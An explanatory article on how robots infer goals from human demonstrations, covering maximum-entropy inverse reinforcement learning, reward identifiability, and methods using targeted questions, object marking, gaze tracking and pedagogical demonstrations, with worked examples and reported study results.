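If a conflict test shows that the robot carries the mug to a patch of the picture, the person can record more demonstrations. They can also switch to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what they were trying to achieve instead of copying their movements. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number that scores what happens, and searches for the behaviour that earns the most. The inverse method infers the reward from the demonstrated behaviour.

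### The usual model

An engineer first lists features φ that might matter in each situation, such as the mug's tilt or its distance from the shelf. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the demonstrator as maximising a weighted sum of such features:

R(s) = θ·φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …

where s is a situation and each weight θ sets how much a feature counts. Adding up the features over a whole movement τ gives Φ(τ). Because people don't perform tasks perfectly, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make better movements more probable without ruling out worse ones:

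P(τ) = exp(θ·Φ(τ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(θ·Φ) over every movement the learner considers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights until each feature's predicted average matches its average in the demonstrations.

Ziebart and colleagues tested this on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described routes by 22 features, such as road type and kinds of turn, and learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips. The model then predicted the route of each remaining trip from its start and destination. The predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' routes, compared with 72.4% for the fastest routes. The model used the same weights for every destination, which is the main advantage of inferring goals.

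### A weight that the demonstrations can't determine

Suppose the robot considers only two movements, one that keeps the mug upright and one that tilts it. Feature φ₁ is 1 if the mug stays upright and 0 if it tilts. Feature φ₂ is 1 if the camera is on the left, which it always is. The probability of the upright movement is then

exp(θ₁ + θ₂) / (exp(θ₁ + θ₂) + exp(θ₂)) = exp(θ₁) / (exp(θ₁) + 1)

The camera's weight cancels out. If the person keeps the mug upright in nine of ten recordings, θ₁ is ln 9, or about 2.2, but θ₂ could be 0, 50 or −50. The camera feature averages 1 both in the demonstrations and in the predictions, so training never changes its weight, however many recordings there are.

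Two features that always agree cause a related problem. Let φ₁ now be 1 if the mug ends up on the shelf, and φ₂ be 1 if it ends up at the upper right of the picture. While the camera stays still, φ₁ and φ₂ are equal for every movement. From nine successes in ten, we can then infer that the two weights add up to 2.2, but not how much of that total belongs to each.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

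This ambiguity was known before the exponential model. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, under which all behaviours are equally good.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how much remains unknown under a version of the exponential model. With n situations and k possible actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities of the actions in each situation add up to 1, so even perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. With 10 situations and 4 actions, that is 30 numbers for 40 unknowns.

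The recordings don't show whether the person values an action itself or its result. If the shelf never moves, a reward for opening the gripper at a certain height explains the recordings just as well as a reward for the mug standing on the shelf. If somebody later lowers the shelf, a robot with the first reward will drop the mug.

Cao and colleagues also proved that observing the same goal in two environments can be enough to determine the reward, except for a constant that has no effect on behaviour. The environments have to differ enough in what the actions lead to. If they are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policy can become large errors in the reward, so moving the shelf by a centimetre would probably help little. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already shown that if the experimenter can choose the environments freely, a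 small number is enough to determine the reward, except for superficial differences such as multiplying every reward by two.

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many people demonstrate the task. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves this for problems with exogenous variables, such as the weather, which change regardless of what anyone in the task does. A person who loves sunshine and one who hates it put the mug on the shelf in the same way. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot can't affect the variable either.

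### What goal inference removes and what it absorbs

Goal inference removes an incidental feature that isn't on the list, because the reward can't depend on it. It also usually removes listed features that no available movement can change, such as the camera position in the first example, because their weights stay at their starting values, normally zero or close to it.

Inferring the goal picks up incidental features that the demonstrator could have changed but didn't. Suppose the person moved slowly in all fifty recordings because the controls were awkward. If the robot also considers fast movements, the recordings look like strong evidence that the person prefers to move slowly, and the weight on slowness grows until something in the training procedure limits it. Copying would have reproduced the slow pace too, so inferring the goal has no advantage here.

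A short list can leave out something that matters. If the engineer omits the mug's tilt, the robot can't learn to keep the mug upright, even though every recording shows it upright. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to get the missing information from the demonstrator.

### A robot that names what it is unsure about

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so its distance from the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. Perhaps the distance doesn't matter, or perhaps the person was too busy to control it. To represent this, the researchers give each feature a second number, β, for how carefully the person attended to it:

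P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(τ) + …)

Only the product of β and θ affects the demonstrations. A feature the person ignored therefore looks the same as one that has no importance. The method tries to tell them apart in five steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5.2 in the experiments, removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider relevant to the task.
2. The software measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations.
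3. It compares this variation with simulated behaviour that did or didn't optimise the feature, then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable set of neglected features.
4. The robot names those features, for example with "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations that take them into account.
5. The software learns the weights from both sets of demonstrations. For the named features it relies mainly on the new set, and for the others mainly on the old one.

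In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup across a table. Four features were relevant to the task, and the simulated person neglected one or two of them in ten initial demonstrations. With up to five more demonstrations, the method generally recovered the reward better than asking about features at random, though the advantage varied. The method gained little when the neglected feature was height above the table, because the initial demonstrations happened to handle height well.

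The researchers then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features under three conditions. The robot either named the feature, first performed the task as it currently understood it, or just asked for more demonstrations. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021, where 1 is the range of rewards among the test movements. In the other two conditions, the extra demonstrations made the reward worse, by 0.016 and 0.018.

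Much of this small gain came from the separate weighting in step 5. Without it, even the demonstrations that followed an explanation made the reward worse, by 0.017. With the weighting applied in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. So asking the question seems to help mainly because the software learns what the person was attending to. That is still useful, because people who only watched the robot often misidentified what it had got wrong.

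The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the results don't show what happens when it asks about the wrong one. The method flags features that vary a lot. The slow pace in the mug recordings hardly varies, so, like the fixed camera, it would look like something the person had carefully controlled.

### Marking what matters while demonstrating

The demonstrator can also point out the relevant objects from the start, without waiting for a question. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) combines this with copying the demonstrator, so the robot learns which parts of the scene to use without having to infer a reward.

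1. Before recording, the person sticks small patterned cubes on the relevant objects, such as the cup and the coffee machine. The robot's camera tracks the cubes' positions.
2. While demonstrating, the person names relevant objects aloud. Software finds those objects in the images and blacks out everything else. It also paints over the cubes.
3. A network learns to predict the person's movements from the blacked-out images. Part of its internal representation has to match the recorded positions of the cubes.
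4. A second network learns to produce the same representation from the full images, so the robot needs neither cubes nor spoken instructions when it works by itself.

The tests included three simulated tasks and four real ones. In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block that had always been on the left or right of the table in training. After 120 demonstrations, the method almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while every other method succeeded less than 20% of the time. The real tasks contained deliberate spurious correlations, such as a yellow cup that always stood behind the button the robot had to press. With 10 or 20 demonstrations per task, the method did better than two alternatives on all four real tasks.

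A study with 10 users tested whether marking is worth the time. Each person had five minutes to teach the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, once with cubes and speech and once without. They averaged about 9 demonstrations with the cubes and speech and 11 without. Dai and colleagues then pooled the users' recordings and trained each method on about seven minutes of them. The robot succeeded more than 77% of the time with the cubes and speech, compared with about 40% for ordinary behavioural cloning. Each figure comes from nine test scenes and three training runs, and eight of the ten users had interacted with robots before. Even so, adding cubes and speech was a better use of the users' time than giving two more demonstrations.

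The researchers acknowledge that people may forget a relevant object or mention an irrelevant one. Forgetting could make learning harder, because the software blacks out everything the person didn't mention. If the person steers around a kettle without mentioning it, the network has to learn the detour from images in which the kettle is missing.

### Using the demonstrator's gaze

Recording where people look requires no list and almost no effort from them. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, did this with an eye tracker mounted below the demonstrator's screen. For each frame, they made a map with a bright spot where the person was looking. They added fainter, wider spots for where the person had looked just before and would look just after. The network then learned by behavioural cloning with an extra penalty:

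total error = error in predicted actions + λ × difference between the network's activity and the gaze map

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This encourages the network to respond most strongly to the parts of the image that the person looked at. The trained policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games. They also tested misleading versions that displayed the previous action, as in the experiments on causal confusion. On average, using gaze raised scores over ordinary behavioural cloning by 13.0% in the normal games and 27.1% in the misleading ones. The best similar method raised them by 5.2% and 12.8%. In a driving simulator, with 20 demonstrations of each of 10 tasks, using gaze improved the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones.

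Gaze only partly makes up for a misleading input. In 11 of the 15 games, the policy trained with gaze and the misleading number scored lower than one trained by ordinary cloning without the number. Covering a known indicator is therefore usually better, and gaze is more useful when nobody knows what to cover. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also note that experts sometimes look at distractions, and that their method doesn't address policies that copy their own past actions.

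A gaze map shows where the relevant information is, but not what it is. Someone who watches the mug all the way to the shelf could be attending to its tilt, its height or how full it is.

### Learners that expect a teacher

A learner can also get more from the demonstrations themselves if it assumes that somebody chose them to be informative. *Showing versus Doing* illustrates this with the concept "even numbers". The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally probable if the numbers come at random from the same finite range, but only the second is a helpful lesson. A person who is teaching should therefore prefer demonstrations from which an observer would infer the right goal:

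P(τ | θ), when teaching ∝ P(θ | τ)ᵅ

The right-hand side starts with the probability that an ordinary observer would infer the goal θ after seeing the movement τ. The higher α is, the more strongly the teacher prefers the clearest demonstrations.

People do behave somewhat like this. In one experiment, 59 participants moved to one of three goals on a grid. Those who were showing a partner where the goal was took the less ambiguous route in 1.82 of every 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were just trying to reach it. In the experiment with coloured tiles, a standard algorithm for inferring rewards, which didn't assume that anyone was teaching it, recovered the true values more accurately from people who were demonstrating the task than from people who were just doing it.

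A learner that does make the assumption can apply Bayes' rule to the teacher's choice, which makes each demonstration stronger evidence. Suppose people who want to keep the mug away from a laptop take a detour 80% of the time, and people who don't care take it 20% of the time. With equal priors, one detour gives an ordinary learner odds of 4 to 1, or 80% confidence, that the laptop matters. With an α of 2, a learner that expects teaching calculates that a teacher who didn't care would take the detour with probability

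0.2² / (0.2² + 0.8²) = 1/17

The corresponding figure for a teacher who did care is 16/17, which makes the odds 16 to 1 and the confidence 94%. After three detours, the odds are 4,096 to 1 instead of 64 to 1.

If the person was only taking a habitual route, the ordinary learner's odds were correct, and those of the learner who assumes a careful teacher are far too high. That learner would also misread what the demonstrations leave out. A careful teacher who didn't care about the camera's position would have moved it, so the learner would infer from the fixed camera that its position matters, much as a learner does under the size principle. Careless demonstrations are common. Even the teachers in the games by Sumers and colleagues mostly just played for the highest score.

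It seems safer to ask people to teach without having the learner assume that they did. The result with the standard algorithm suggests that this keeps some of the benefit without the risk of reading too much into the demonstrations. This advice applies to reward inference but not to behavioural cloning, which would also copy the loops people make when teaching.

### What questions cost and what nobody lists

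Targeted questions may save demonstrations, but Merker and colleagues found no sign that they make demonstrating easier. Participants reported about the same workload in all three conditions and took about 15 to 17 seconds per demonstration. Five people preferred having the robot name the feature, five preferred watching it perform the task, and two preferred no guidance. One participant found that knowing what confused the robot made them think harder about how to correct it.

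For future work, the researchers suggest an easier approach, which is to ask whether a feature matters before requesting any demonstrations. For the mug, a person could answer "Does it matter where the camera is?" in a few seconds, while no number of left-camera recordings could settle the question. It is worth asking if the answer could change what the robot does and a mistake would be worse than the interruption. The questions to experts in the work on causal confusion follow similar logic.

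The strongest objection to all these methods is that people can't list everything that matters. Few people would think to mention that a mug's handle shouldn't stick out over the edge of the shelf, and a robot can't ask about a feature that isn't on its list of candidates. Long lists are also hard to compute with, because each added feature doubles the number of possible sets of neglected features. With 20 features, there are over a million. A language model can shorten the list to keep the calculation feasible, but it may remove an unusual preference, and then the robot will never ask about it.

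A language model can help people build the list by proposing features for them to accept or reject, since recognising that a feature matters is usually easier than thinking of it unprompted. People can also find features by watching the robot. Some participants in the study by Merker and colleagues found it easier to correct a movement they had just seen than to respond to a description. A person who sees the handle sticking out will know at once that something is wrong and can add the handle to the list.
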